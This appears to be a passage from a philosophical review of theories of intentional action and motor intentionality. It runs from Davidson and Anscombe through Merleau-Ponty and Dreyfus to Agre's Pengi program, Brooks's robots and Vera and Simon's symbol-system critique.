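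The cases in Rosalind Hursthouse's 1991 paper "Arational Actions" pose a greater threat to Davidson's account because they are clearly intentional. A woman who hates another woman scratches out the eyes in her photograph. Someone jumps for joy, ruffles a child's hair out of affection, or throws a tin opener across the kitchen when it won't work. These people know what they are doing, but they don't do it to achieve anything further. Hursthouse argued that no suitable belief is available to complete Davidson's primary reason. The woman doesn't believe that damaging the photograph will hurt her enemy, and it would be silly to credit her with that belief just to save the theory.

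Davidson's defenders can say that the woman wanted to scratch out the eyes in the picture and believed that she was doing so. Davidson counted passing urges as pro attitudes, so his theory allows this, though the belief then explains very little. Hursthouse's cases are good evidence that an intentional action needn't be a means to anything, but poor evidence for action without mental states, because she explains the actions by mental states such as hatred and joy. Thompson's account fits these cases well. The woman is moving her nails across the paper because she is scratching out the eyes, and that is enough for the scratching to be intentional even though it serves no further end.

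### Two kinds of purposive action

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) proposes that the Mentalist and the Teleologist are each right about different actions. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. The fact that she likes lilies would justify this, and so would the fact that she likes being given flowers of any kind. The Mentalist thinks Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these facts is his reason. The Teleologist thinks it depends on what has to be true for his action to succeed in the normal way. If buying lilies works because Sarah likes lilies, then that fact is his reason. Some Teleologists define normal success by the history of such actions, and others by what the action is suited to bring about.

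Butterfill thinks the Teleologist is right about many unreflective actions. When people see the last bus about to leave, they run. They may be hoping to reach the door in time or that the driver will see them and wait, and often they couldn't say which. They have a purpose, and there are facts that make running a sensible way to achieve it, but awareness of those facts as reasons isn't why they run.

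Butterfill's main evidence is an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They let a rat learn that pressing a lever produced sugar solution. Then they made the rat ill, which gave it an aversion to the solution, and kept it away from the solution until it had recovered. When the rat returned to the lever, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. Once some solution arrived, the rat avoided it and soon stopped pressing. If learned associations had controlled the pressing, the aversion should have weakened it from the start, and encountering the solution again should have changed nothing. It seems more likely that the rat was pressing to get sugar and hadn't yet found out that it no longer liked it. Butterfill concludes that the pressing had a purpose, although rats probably can't think about their reasons as reasons. He grants that someone may yet explain the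 result by associations.

Butterfill gives an example of an action that only the Mentalist can explain. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He has a purpose, but he is being irrational. The Teleologist can't count his overtaking as purposive, because there are no conditions under which it would normally impress Ayesha. A Teleologist might reply that showing off impresses some people and that Tom has picked the wrong passenger. But that would make Tom mistaken rather than irrational, and he already knows that his driving won't impress Ayesha.

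Butterfill's distinction is persuasive, and it improves on Davidson's treatment of the walker in one way. If the sidestep is like running for the bus, we can explain it by the fact that a bollard was in the way, even if the walker never thought of the bollard as a reason. But Butterfill shows only that some purposive actions do not require awareness of reasons, not that there can be purpose without a mind. Both of his theorists accept that agents need beliefs, or some other state that carries information, and that these help cause what agents do. Both also begin their explanations with what the agent intends, and Butterfill says that even the rat intends to get the sugar.

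### What makes the "because" true

These views still have to meet Davidson's challenge about Larry, who went to the barber for a haircut and not for cream soda. Speaks presses this challenge against Thompson. Suppose we had a complete list of everyone's actions and mental states, and of what caused what. Leaving deviant causal chains aside, we could use it to work out which actions were intentional on Davidson's theory. It isn't clear that we could do this on Thompson's theory, because we would also need to know which actions people were doing because they were doing others, in his special sense of "because".

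One reply uses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Philosophers who explain actions by their goals say these facts depend on how the action is directed at its goal, not on causal relations between mental states and movements.

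Counterfactuals alone can't explain what makes something a person's reason for acting. Speaks notes that a man who broke his nose because he tripped on a rug wouldn't have broken it otherwise, but tripping was not his reason for breaking it. People can also have a backup reason for doing something. Suppose Larry went out because he needed a haircut, but would have gone for the soda if he hadn't needed one. The haircut was his reason for going, even though he would have gone without it.

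The other reply is to treat this "because" as basic, without analysing it. This sounds evasive, but Davidson is not much better off, since he never managed to say what the "right way" of causing an action is. His account still has one advantage, which is that it connects reasons with causation, a notion we need for other purposes, while his opponents ask us to accept a kind of explanation that we use only for agents and perhaps other living things.

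### Practical knowledge and animals

Anscombe has an answer to Davidson's challenge that Thompson makes less use of. The pumper knows without watching himself that he is moving his arm in order to poison the people in the house, just as people can know what they are writing without looking at the page. She calls this practical knowledge and, following Aquinas, describes it as "the cause of what it understands". On the usual reading she means a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, so the pumper's understanding of what he is doing makes it a poisoning and sets the standard by which it succeeds or fails.

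This brings the mind back in, but Anscombe never claimed that intentional actions are mindless. She claims that the agent's understanding is part of the action, rather than a separate event that happens first and sets the body moving. So she explains how an action can be on purpose without being caused by a belief and desire, but gives no reason to think that an action could be on purpose, or about anything, without a mind.

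Anscombe may also have required too much knowledge for intentional action. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies, with no idea whether he is succeeding. If he is, he seems to be making them intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that if he can check the copies and try again, he does know that he is making ten copies, even though the first attempt may fall short. If he has only one attempt, they say, his success involves too much luck to be intentional. A later example by John Schwenkler avoids this reply. A man is filling one of several cisterns, knowing that some are broken but not which. His happens to be sound, and he is in full control of the pumping. He is filling it intentionally, but he can't know that he is. An agent seems to need some awareness of what they are doing, but that awareness may fall short of knowledge.

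Animals can't answer the question "Why?", but Anscombe did not want to exclude them. She says that "intentional" relates to a form of description, which we apply to a cat when we say it is crouching and slinking along because it is stalking a bird. We ask and answer the question for the cat, using a wider description of what it is doing. But she knows that a wider description is not enough, since we can redescribe any event by its effects, and that the cat also has to perceive the bird.

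This is a sensible reply, though perceiving a bird is not the same as knowing that one is stalking it, so Anscombe requires less of cats than of people. The reply also matters for the sonar robot. We can say that the robot is slowing one wheel because it is turning away from the wall, which has the same form as the explanation of the cat's crouching. If that form were sufficient, the robot would be acting intentionally. If the agent must also perceive what it is dealing with, the order of the action is not enough, and we still have to determine whether an echo that turns a wheel amounts to perceiving a wall.

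## The view that the skilled body is directed at things without representing them

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty describes a woman who keeps the feather in her hat clear of anything that might damage it, without calculating any distances. He also points out that people walk through a doorway without comparing its width with their own. He thought the body itself is directed at things in such cases. He called this motor intentionality and placed it somewhere between a reflex and a thought about a movement.

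Stepping round a bollard while talking is much like protecting the feather. If Merleau-Ponty is right, the sidestep can be about the bollard even if the walker has no belief about the bollard, because the walker's body is dealing with it.

### The patient Schneider

Merleau-Ponty's best-known evidence comes from Johann Schneider, a soldier with brain damage. *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider* (Jensen, 2009) traces his case back to the original reports. Schneider was a 24-year-old mineworker serving in the German army when splinters from a mine hit the back of his head in June 1915. The psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein studied him in Frankfurt from 1916. He had visual agnosia, which meant he could no longer recognise objects by their shape, but he learned to make wallets and later ran a grocery shop.

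Schneider could take out his handkerchief and blow his nose like anyone else, and he quickly reached for the spot where a mosquito was biting him. But when the doctors blindfolded him and asked him to point to his nose, he couldn't do it straight away. Jensen reports that he also had trouble grasping his nose on request in these tests, so the common summary that he could grasp but not point is only roughly right. He performed habitual actions easily but found isolated movements made to order difficult. When someone asked him to draw a circle in the air, he moved his whole body, then waved his arm until he recognised part of a circle, which he promptly finished.

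Merleau-Ponty used Schneider's case to argue against "intellectualism", the view that in every intentional action a mental representation causes a physical movement. One of his arguments starts from the fact that Schneider could grasp his nose to blow it but could not point to it. If Schneider represented where his nose was when he blew it, he should have been able to use that representation to point. If he didn't, people can reach for something on purpose without representing where it is. His muscles do not explain the difference, since both movements use the same ones. Nor was the grasping a reflex, because he could also perform habitual actions when asked.

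Schneider understood the request to trace a circle, since he could tell when he had got it wrong, and his arm was capable of the movement. So understanding a movement and having a body that can make it are not enough to perform it. Merleau-Ponty concluded that Schneider lacked motor intentionality, which normally connects the two.

In the argument about grasping, Schneider has kept his motor intentionality, but in the argument about the circle he has lost it. Richard Zaner pointed out this apparent contradiction in 1964. Jensen resolves it by treating motor intentionality as a matter of degree. Most people are aware of many things they could do in their surroundings, but Schneider was aware of very few. For example, he walked past Goldstein's house without recognising it unless he had set out to visit. Jensen's reading removes the contradiction but weakens the argument about grasping, because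 Schneider's grasping is no longer an intact ordinary skill.

Jackson (2017), in *Maurice Merleau-Ponty's concept of motor intentionality*, argues that even Schneider's habitual movements were abnormal. If something interrupted him, he couldn't carry on, whereas most people can slip on an icy pavement and keep walking. Jackson thinks that skilled action normally combines responding to a situation with giving it a meaning, and that these two powers were separated in Schneider. Some of the evidence for this is doubtful. Merleau-Ponty quotes Schneider as saying that he was scarcely aware of any voluntary initiative in his movements, but Jensen found that the words are Goldstein's and describe how a normal person experiences everyday routines.

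The case itself is also in doubt. The neurologist Georg Goldenberg argued that the studies are useless as science because the doctors were too attached to a theory and the patient was too eager to please. Jensen disagrees, partly because later patients with impaired vision have, like Schneider, traced shapes with their movements to recognise them. Still, one disputed patient is weak evidence for a theory. The case may also show a breakdown in how thought and movement normally work together, rather than a kind of directedness that doesn't need thought.

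### Grasping and pointing

A better argument starts from what healthy people need to understand about a thing's location. Kelly (2002), in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans the idea that pointing picks out an object by its location on an objective map, which distinguishes it from everything else in the universe. Nobody needs this to grasp a coffee mug, because it is enough to know where the mug is in relation to oneself.

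Knowing the mug's objective location would not be enough either. A mug glued to the table is in the same place as before, but it has to be pried loose before anyone can drink from it. A rubber ball in that place would need a different grip. Kelly concludes that when people grasp something, they prepare to deal with the whole object, not just its location.

This also explains why pointing and grasping fail differently. If a thief has taken a table, its owner can still point to where it was. But someone who hallucinates a mug can't grasp it, only grasp at the place where it seems to be. Kelly cites an experiment by Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor in which people either reached for an object in front of them or mimed reaching for one they remembered. When they mimed, they still opened their hands according to the object's size, but they formed their grip differently.

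Kelly's most ambitious claim is that motor intentionality has a different logical form from belief. We can separate the content of a belief from the attitude, because one person can believe that a slot is at 45 degrees while another hopes that it is. A patient, D.F., could post a card through a slot although she couldn't report its angle. She later learned to begin posting, stop, and say that the slot was "this way". But Kelly suspects that she was then reporting the angle of her hand, and would have given the same answer if somebody had turned the slot after she stopped. If so, she understood the slot's angle only while she was posting the card, and that understanding was not something she could believe or doubt.

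Kelly makes a good case that grasping and pointing depend on different ways of understanding where a thing is, but it doesn't follow that grasping involves no representation. A person could represent the mug's position relative to their hand, its weight, and even the glue. José Luis Bermúdez, whom Jensen discusses, interprets Schneider's grasping and pointing as relying on two representations of the same place. The motor representations that Butterfill and Sinigaglia describe would also fit, since they guide a grasp but can't serve as premises in reasoning.

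### Directedness that belongs to the movement

*Making Room for Bodily Intentionality* (2008) uses Merleau-Ponty to argue, against Davidson's theory, that some bodily behaviour is "autonomously intentional". This means that its intentionality doesn't derive from mental states, as non-mental intentionality requires. The claim covers only such behaviour and leaves open how deliberate action works. Someone's hand might be directed at a telephone in this way even if a belief and a desire explain why they decided to make the call.

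Merleau-Ponty's general reason for thinking that directedness belongs to the movement is that otherwise it is hard to see how the agent, rather than the agent's nerves, is doing anything. If a movement were in itself only something that happens in the body, and all the directedness were in a prior representation, the representation would set off the movement much as a tap below the knee sets off a kick. Davidson's example of a climber illustrates the problem, since the climber's belief and desire set off a movement that he didn't make on purpose. If the movement is directed from the start, a theory doesn't need to explain how separate thought and movement are connected.

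This is an advantage over Davidson's theory. But even if beliefs and desires can't explain a movement's directedness, some other mental state might, such as perceiving the telephone. McDowell argues that an intention in action is the acting itself, described in a way that brings out its psychological side, rather than a separate item that causes the acting. On this view the movement has its own directedness, but it is mental as well as bodily throughout.

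### Skilled coping

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned Merleau-Ponty's idea into a general account of skill. Learner drivers follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. As they gain experience, they respond to finer differences between situations, and eventually they no longer need the rules. An expert leaving a motorway slows down by feel. Dreyfus called this skilled coping, and said the situation "solicits" the response.

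According to Dreyfus, people who are coping well feel a tension whenever they depart from the best position for what they are doing, and they move to reduce it. In an art gallery, people move closer to a picture or further away until they can see it well, without deciding on a distance. In tennis, an expert's arm goes up and the racket turns to meet the ball, though the player may have no idea of the angle. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Body Language*, Dreyfus says this requires neither propositional representations in the mind nor brain states that we could interpret as having a meaning.

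He compared the tennis swing to a soap bubble. The film becomes a sphere because each part responds to local forces, and nothing in it represents a sphere. He thought a swing could come out right in a similar way, without the player representing the result.

Dreyfus also had evidence about experts. Air Force psychologists found that instructor pilots did not scan their instruments in the order they taught their students, although the instructors thought they did. Dreyfus and his brother asked Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion, to play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

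These cases show that experts can act without conscious plans and often don't know how they do things, but not that experts have no goals. Kaplan was presumably trying to win, and the pilots wanted to know what the plane was doing. The soap bubble shows even less, because it is no more directed at being round than a river is directed at the rock it flows past. Something must distinguish the tennis player from the bubble, and the obvious candidate in Dreyfus's account is that the player feels the tension.

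### Searle on success and failure

Skilled coping can succeed or fail, so it has what John Searle called conditions of satisfaction. Searle held that the agent's intention represents those conditions.

*Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, by Gehrman and Schwenkler, describes Dreyfus's reply to Searle. Searle believed that acting involves an experience of causing one's own movement. Dreyfus said that people have no such experience when they roll over in bed or drum their fingers during a dull lecture. Searle also believed that people know what they are doing without observing it. Against this, Dreyfus liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. Dreyfus thought Searle had given a good description of effortful action, such as learning a new skill, but had wrongly applied it to everything people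 do.

Dreyfus accepted that coping can succeed or fail, but he denied that the agent has to represent what would count as success. A tennis stroke can be better or worse at restoring the player's balance with the situation on the court, whether or not the player has that result in mind.

This answer is coherent but doesn't refute Searle. Descriptions of experience can show that people aren't aware of representing a goal, but they can't rule out an unconscious representation. Gehrman and Schwenkler suggest that Dreyfus was mainly trying to offer an account at least as plausible as the standard one. He succeeded, and also showed that Searle was wrong to think a special experience accompanies every intentional action.

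### McDowell on concepts in action

John McDowell agreed with Dreyfus that skilled people often act without deliberating. *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010) finds that both stress bodily skill and sensitivity to the particular situation. But McDowell held that human perception and action involve concepts even when nobody is reflecting. A person and a dog may catch a frisbee equally well, but only the person puts into practice a concept of what to do, such as "catching this".

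Much of their debate concerned the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who began to have trouble throwing. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a book on the debate, Dreyfus thought Knoblauch had begun to think about his throwing. McDowell replied that even when Knoblauch was playing well, he knew he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. The reviewer objects that this knowledge is too general to explain why he threw exactly as he did. Experts can also be wrong about their own skills. Many cricketers are convinced that they keep their eye on the ball when they bat, but experiments have shown that they don't.

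McDowell can accept much of this. He grants that people don't know what their hips and knees are doing when they walk. He suggests that their movements are intentional under descriptions such as "moving as stepping over that obstacle requires", and that they manage the details through ordinary competence. Such a description is better than the one Davidson's theory would give of the sidestep, because it mentions the obstacle. But it best fits walkers who are paying attention. It is hard to see how a concept of the signboard could have guided the steps of the phone users who couldn't report it, unless they had noticed it and forgotten.

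In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), Dreyfus gives a further argument against McDowell. He says that people who monitor what they are doing perform no better than competently, and that this decline would be a mystery if the same concepts were at work whether or not people were paying attention. But it isn't clear that thinking makes experts worse. The philosopher Barbara Montero, drawing on her experience as a ballet dancer, says that dancers think while they perform and may whisper instructions to themselves such as "stretch-lift-whoosh". She also points out that Knoblauch never blamed his problem on thinking. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that highly experienced pilots seem to analyse situations more than those with less experience.

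Dreyfus's account of complete absorption also makes it harder to claim that coping is about objects. He says that a fully absorbed person experiences a field of attractive and repulsive forces. Joseph Schear, the book's editor, takes this to mean that the person experiences no definite objects. If the walker feels only a pull to the left, it is unclear why the step should be about the bollard.

Merleau-Ponty avoids this problem by saying that a reaching hand refers to a "highly specific thing". Jean-Paul Sartre avoids it too, since he describes a runner chasing a streetcar who loses all sense of self but remains aware of the streetcar. Anyone who wants the sidestep to be about the bollard should prefer this more moderate kind of absorption.

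### Motor intentionality with inner representations

We could also accept motor intentionality but reject the claim that it involves no representations. Çavuş and Yoshimi, in *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, agree that people climb stairs and type without explicit thoughts about what they are doing. But even reaching for a glass requires the brain to take account of the glass's position, size and weight, and of anything in the way. They propose that the brain does this with "orienting and binding" representations, which are brain states that combine information from the senses, recur when similar things are present, and guide movement. People may have them without paying attention or being able to report them.

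Çavuş and Yoshimi illustrate this with Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors connect directly to their motors. Two of these machines can circle each other indefinitely without central control. But each machine's sensors track the other's position, and Çavuş and Yoshimi count this tracking as representation.

They also consider evidence that the brain activity behind a familiar action can change over days or weeks. In one computer model, an agent learned to play the video game Pong better than chance, but used its neurons differently each time. They reply that a representation that lasts only as long as an activity can still guide it.

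They are probably right that something in the brain keeps track of the glass, and introspection could not show otherwise. But they are using "representation" in a weak sense, since it isn't obvious that a state can be incorrect just because it reliably accompanies something and guides movement. By their standard, the sonar robot's echo reading represents the wall. So they show that motor intentionality is compatible with very simple representations, but not that it requires anything like a belief.

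### Experience and the mind

The arguments from skill make it plausible that people can act on purpose, and deal with particular things, without a belief and a desire guiding each movement. They don't show that something without a mind could do the same. Merleau-Ponty regarded motor intentionality as a form of consciousness, more to do with "I can" than with "I think". When Dreyfus writes of "non-mental content", he means content that is not conceptual, propositional, rational or linguistic. Someone absorbed in a game could have such content and still have experiences.

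Dan Zahavi objects that Dreyfus sometimes describes absorption as so complete that it leaves no awareness. If skilled people feel a tension when they are out of position, they have experiences and therefore have minds. If they feel nothing, the tension is only a physical imbalance, like the one in a soap film, and Dreyfus hasn't explained why reducing it is directed at anything. The sonar robot responds to its surroundings, but we have no reason to think that it feels any tension, so we can't use a description of what skilled action is like for people to decide whether the robot's turn is about the wall.

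## The view that dealings with objects are themselves about those objects, and the cognitivist reply

To apply to the sonar robot, a theory would have to explain directedness without relying on what an action feels like. It might rely instead on how the agent and the object are connected. Preston (1988), in *Representational and Nonrepresentational Intentionality*, finds the beginnings of such a theory in the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

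On the usual view, which Preston calls the representational theory of intentionality, people are directed at objects because they represent them mentally. She thinks this theory was the real target of Dreyfus's 1972 attack on artificial intelligence. Heidegger offered an alternative in which intentionality takes several forms. In "thematization", a person's inner representations make up a world model, which yields predictions about their surroundings. In "circumspection", a person's directedness depends on their context rather than on what is in their mind.

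Heidegger's best-known example is a hammer. Carpenters who are hammering well don't usually think about the hammer's weight or shape. They deal with it as something for driving in this nail, which holds a board in the shelf they are building. If the hammer is too heavy, they may stop and consider it as an object with a certain weight. Heidegger thought people can consider things this way only because they are already used to dealing with them.

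Preston says that the context has physical, social and linguistic, and temporal dimensions. She mainly rules out inner representations with the structure of language or logic, so the theory might allow simpler inner states, such as the motor representations that Butterfill and Sinigaglia describe. Preston (1994) later argues, in *Behaviorism and mentalism*, that behaviourists and their opponents both separate the inner from the outer and look for whatever controls behaviour. Without these shared assumptions, she thinks, we could explain behaviour by more than what is inside the individual. This proposal is only an outline and needs a worked example.

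### Picking up a cup

Philip Agre, a computer scientist who drew on Heidegger, holds in *Representation and indexicality* (1997) that an agent's actions are "plainly about the world in some sense". Picking up a cup is more than extending his forearm and adjusting his fingers, and we can describe those movements economically only by mentioning the cup and how people use cups. Similarly, we can't make sense of someone studying maps to choose a road without mentioning the roads.

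AI researchers had explained this by saying that the person has a mental representation of the cup or the roads. Agre agrees that people use many kinds of representation, from cookbooks to silent speech. But he thinks the most basic kinds are aspects of how people interact with the world over time, so they can't explain that interaction.

The point about description is too weak to support this. When iron filings gather round a magnet, we can't describe their movement concisely without mentioning the magnet, but the movement isn't about the magnet. The same is true of a river that bends round a rock. Agre's example differs because a cup has a use and the person is using it. His view therefore depends on the idea that a thing can have a role in what an agent is doing.

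### Deictic intentionality

Agre called this kind of directedness deictic intentionality. Linguists use "deictic" for words such as "here", "this" and "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where.

A thermometer illustrates part of the idea. Agre says that it indicates "the temperature here", whether or not its designers thought of it in those terms. This is more specific than temperature in the abstract, but it isn't tied to a particular room. If somebody moved the thermometer from room 11 to room 23, it would soon indicate the temperature in room 23. Similarly, people in a restaurant eat with the fork at their place, treating it as they have treated forks in other restaurants, and don't care which fork it is.

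The thermometer meets only one of the two requirements for deictic intentionality. Its reading depends on its location, but it isn't doing anything in which the temperature plays a part, whereas the diner needs the fork to eat dinner. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) wrote that agents pick things out both "indexically", by their relation to the agent, and "functionally", by their role in the agent's projects. His main example is the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. He called this an "entity" and hyphenated the label to show that it has no internal structure. The label is for the theorist's convenience and is not a phrase in the agent's head.

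The relation consists largely of habits. While Agre is writing, he keeps his cup on a coaster to his left, looks at it when he reaches for it, and puts it back in the same place. Sometimes the relation takes more work, as when somebody in a bar buys another round and has to keep track of whose glass is whose.

Agre contrasted deictic intentionality with programs that give every object its own name, such as CUP-37. If someone's roommate finishes the corn flakes and opens a new box, such a program has to infer that the box on the table is now CFB-137 rather than CFB-136, even though the distinction doesn't matter for eating breakfast. With deictic intentionality, whatever an agent has learned about the-cup-I-am-drinking-from applies to the next cup without further reasoning.

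This way of dealing with things also leads to characteristic mistakes. Agre was once reading a newspaper outside a café when a breeze started, so he put his coffee mug on the paper to hold it down. Later he picked up the mug to drink, and the paper began to blow away. He had been dealing with the mug in two roles without registering that it was the same object. A cognitivist, who explains intelligent behaviour by operations on inner representations, could say that Agre had two mental representations of the mug. The story doesn't rule this out, but it shows that how people deal with an object can depend on its role as well as on which object it is.

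Deictic intentionality describes the distracted walker well. Davidson's theory could count the sidestep as intentional only under a description that leaves out the bollard. On Agre's account, the walker is dealing with the-thing-in-my-way, which at that moment is the bollard, and needn't know that it is a bollard. This account could also explain why some of Hyman and colleagues' phone users couldn't report the signboard. Once it was behind them, it no longer had any role in what they were doing. But an unconscious representation that faded quickly would explain their failure to report it equally well.

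### How Pengi plays a video game

Agre and David Chapman built a program called Pengi to show that a machine could work in this way. Pengi plays an arcade game, Pengo, in which the player controls a penguin in a maze of ice cubes. Bees can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube at it, while the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube at it. The bees tend to move towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a long sequence of planned moves usually fails.

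A conventional program of the time would have named each object, kept an up-to-date world model of the board, searched the model for a plan, and carried out the plan. Pengi has no such model and no stored plan. It has a visual system and a "central system" that selects the moves. The central system is a circuit of gates and wires with no memory of its own, so its output depends only on its incoming signals. These include what the visual system found on the current and previous clock ticks.

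Some of the signals correspond to facts such as whether the-bee-I-am-attacking is running away. If the penguin gives up on one bee and goes after another, the same wires carry the signals about the new bee, and the same responses follow. One of the more urgent facts is that a bee on the far side of the nearest ice cube is closer to the cube than the penguin is. The bee could then kick the cube at the penguin, so the circuit moves the penguin out of the way.

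"Markers" in the visual system link these signals to objects on the screen. A marker works like a finger kept on an object, and it can follow the object as it moves. For example, when Pengi needs to find out what a sliding ice cube will hit, the visual system starts at the marker on the cube, moves along in the direction of travel, and puts another marker on the first thing it meets. It can then supply the central system with facts about that object.

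Pengi's best trick involves two ice cubes. When no cube is in line with a bee, the visual system finds one that would slide along a clear channel and stop in line with the bee, against another cube. The penguin kicks the cube into position, moves behind it, and kicks it at the bee.

Nothing in Pengi represents these two steps, although they look like a plan. Pengi makes the second kick because a cube is now in line with a bee, not because it has reached step two of a stored plan, and it would do the same if the cube had been there all along. If another bee comes too close, or the cube gets knocked away, the signals change and so does the move. Agre calls this continually redeciding what to do. He reports that Pengi played slightly better than he did, though Chapman, an expert, used subtler tactics.

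Pengi shows that behaviour can be flexible and organised around a goal without a stored plan or a map. It is less convincing as an example of a relation to real things, because Agre and Chapman didn't have a working system for the early stages of vision, so the program read from the game's own data what the visual operations would have detected. This is a serious gap in an argument that directedness lies in the causal connection between agent and object. Agre himself criticised other AI programs for being tested in simulated worlds where perception was too easy.

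### Surroundings that make action simpler

Pengo is also unusual because its player can't do much to make the bees easier to keep track of, whereas in ordinary life people put things where they will find them again. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, use "lifeworld" to mean an environment described in terms of the customary activities that go on there. A cat and a person in the same kitchen have different lifeworlds, because the cupboards, the window sill and the space under a chair matter to them in different ways.

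The psychologist James Gibson had already suggested that animals directly perceive "affordances", such as a handle's suitability for grasping. Agre and Horswill think that perception needs a causal explanation, and that its categories come from culture, whereas Gibson took them to be biological.

Much of their paper is about how customs save people from remembering things or working them out. Shoppers don't need to know where a particular shop keeps its butter, because shops keep it with the other dairy products, which are easy to see from a distance. Cooks don't need to remember whether the eggs are already broken if they can see at a glance. Hospital staff can't see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, but they can treat one in a paper wrapper as clean and one in the bin as dirty.

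These examples support Preston's claim that context matters. A nurse reaching for a clean tongue depressor relies on the wrapper and on a system of hospital practices, and needs only a simple inner state to pick the right one. But the wrapper indicates that the depressor is clean only because other people put it there for that purpose. So the examples show that the individual's own mind can contribute less to the action's directedness, but not that this directedness arises without any minds.

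### Brooks's robot

Rodney Brooks built physical robots that wandered round offices and relied much less on human customs. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, describe how one of them avoided obstacles. Its lowest layer of control used sonar to produce a new "map" every second, showing the distance to whatever lay in each direction. One component checked the map for an object directly ahead and, if it found one, sent a command to halt. Another treated each reading as a force pushing the robot away and added up the forces. If the total was large enough, the robot turned to face directly away from it.

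Higher layers made the robot wander and explore, and could override the lower ones. Each layer received only the information it needed. The robot had no central representation of the office and discarded information after using it.

This is almost exactly the sonar robot that we have been comparing with the pedestrian. Despite the talk of forces, the wall doesn't push the robot the way the rock pushes the river's water aside. The "force" is a number that the robot computes from echoes, and it can fail to match what is there. That gives us a reason to treat the robot differently from the river. But the difference lies in a signal inside the robot, which cognitivists would call a representation.

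### Vera and Simon's critique

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon made this reply in detail. Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had long argued that intelligence consists in processing symbols. They argued against "situated action", a label for the work of Agre, Chapman, Brooks and others who doubted this.

Vera and Simon define symbols as patterns that a system can compare and respond to differently, and that designate something. A pattern designates a thing if the system can use the pattern to access that thing, so as to affect it or be affected by it. A symbol needn't be a word, and nobody has to be conscious of it. A pattern of stimulation may produce a symbol for a cat even if no cat is there.

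By this definition, Brooks's robots are "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". They convert sonar readings into symbols, process them, and produce further symbols to control the motors. Pengi is a symbol system too. Agre and Chapman had denied that it used symbols in the traditional sense, because a label such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" isn't tied to one particular bee. Vera and Simon reply that the label is a symbol for whichever bee is doing the chasing. Words such as "this" and "she" are also symbols, even though they don't stand for the same thing every time.

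Vera and Simon make a similar point about markers. The bees carry no physical marks, so the markers must be inside Pengi. Agre says that Pengi maintains a causal relation to the bee, but Vera and Simon object that this doesn't explain how. They argue that an agent can't keep dealing with the same object "magically", with no corresponding change in its own state.

Vera and Simon treat human skill the same way. An experienced driver follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel, and Gibson might have said that the driver simply perceives where the road can be driven. Vera and Simon think that a complicated perceptual process produces a simple inner symbol meaning that the road curves left, which triggers another meaning "turn left". The response seems direct because the driver is aware of little of this process. They conclude that affordances are "in the head".

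The argument about markers is strong, because something in Pengi has to change when it switches from one bee to another, or it couldn't treat them differently. But this shows only that Pengi needs an inner state, and whether that state is a symbol depends on the definition. Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol system also requires a memory that can store and modify structures of symbols, and Pengi has very little memory. They allow that we needn't think of a link between a condition and an action as symbolised if it is "wired in", as Pengi's links are, though they add that the signals at each end still denote things.

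### The Tower of Hanoi

Vera and Simon also wanted to show that a symbol system can behave as flexibly as Pengi. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

One way to solve the puzzle is to split it into smaller ones. To move the largest disk, the player first has to move all the others out of the way, which is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. A program can do this by keeping a list of unfinished goals in memory, without looking at the disks. But if somebody moves a disk while the program is running, the list no longer matches the disks' positions and the program can't recover.

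Vera and Simon describe another program, which looks at the puzzle before each move. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the goal peg and moves it there if it can. Otherwise it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that to the remaining peg. It continues like this until it finds a disk it can move, then moves it and looks at the puzzle again.

Suppose three disks are on the left-hand peg and have to go to the right-hand one. The medium disk is on top of the large one and keeps it from moving, and the small disk does the same to the medium one. So the small disk goes to the right-hand peg. On the next look, the medium disk can go to the middle. Now only the small disk is in the way, so it goes to the middle too, and the large disk can move to the right.

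This program needs no stored plan or list of goals. It can stop and start again, and it still works if somebody interferes. It picks out disks by their current role, just as Pengi picks out bees, yet it plainly processes symbols. So we can't infer from an agent's flexibility that it has no internal symbols.

Vera and Simon add that beginners often use versions of this strategy, while more practised people tend to plan how to move whole stacks. This is awkward for Dreyfus, who thought skill develops in the other direction, from following rules to responding directly. But a puzzle that allows unlimited time for thought may not show how skill develops in fast activities such as tennis.

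### Harder tasks

Vera and Simon doubted that systems without plans could do much more than Pengi and Brooks's robots already did. Pengo, the game Pengi plays, is fairly simple because everything that matters is on the screen and the player controls only one figure. Brooks had hoped to build a robot with the intelligence of an insect by 1990, but Vera and Simon had seen no report that he had succeeded. A chimpanzee, by contrast, can go straight back to hidden food in a familiar area, even if someone carried the chimpanzee there by another route to show it the food. Vera and Simon took this to require a lasting representation of the area that the animal can use to work out something new.

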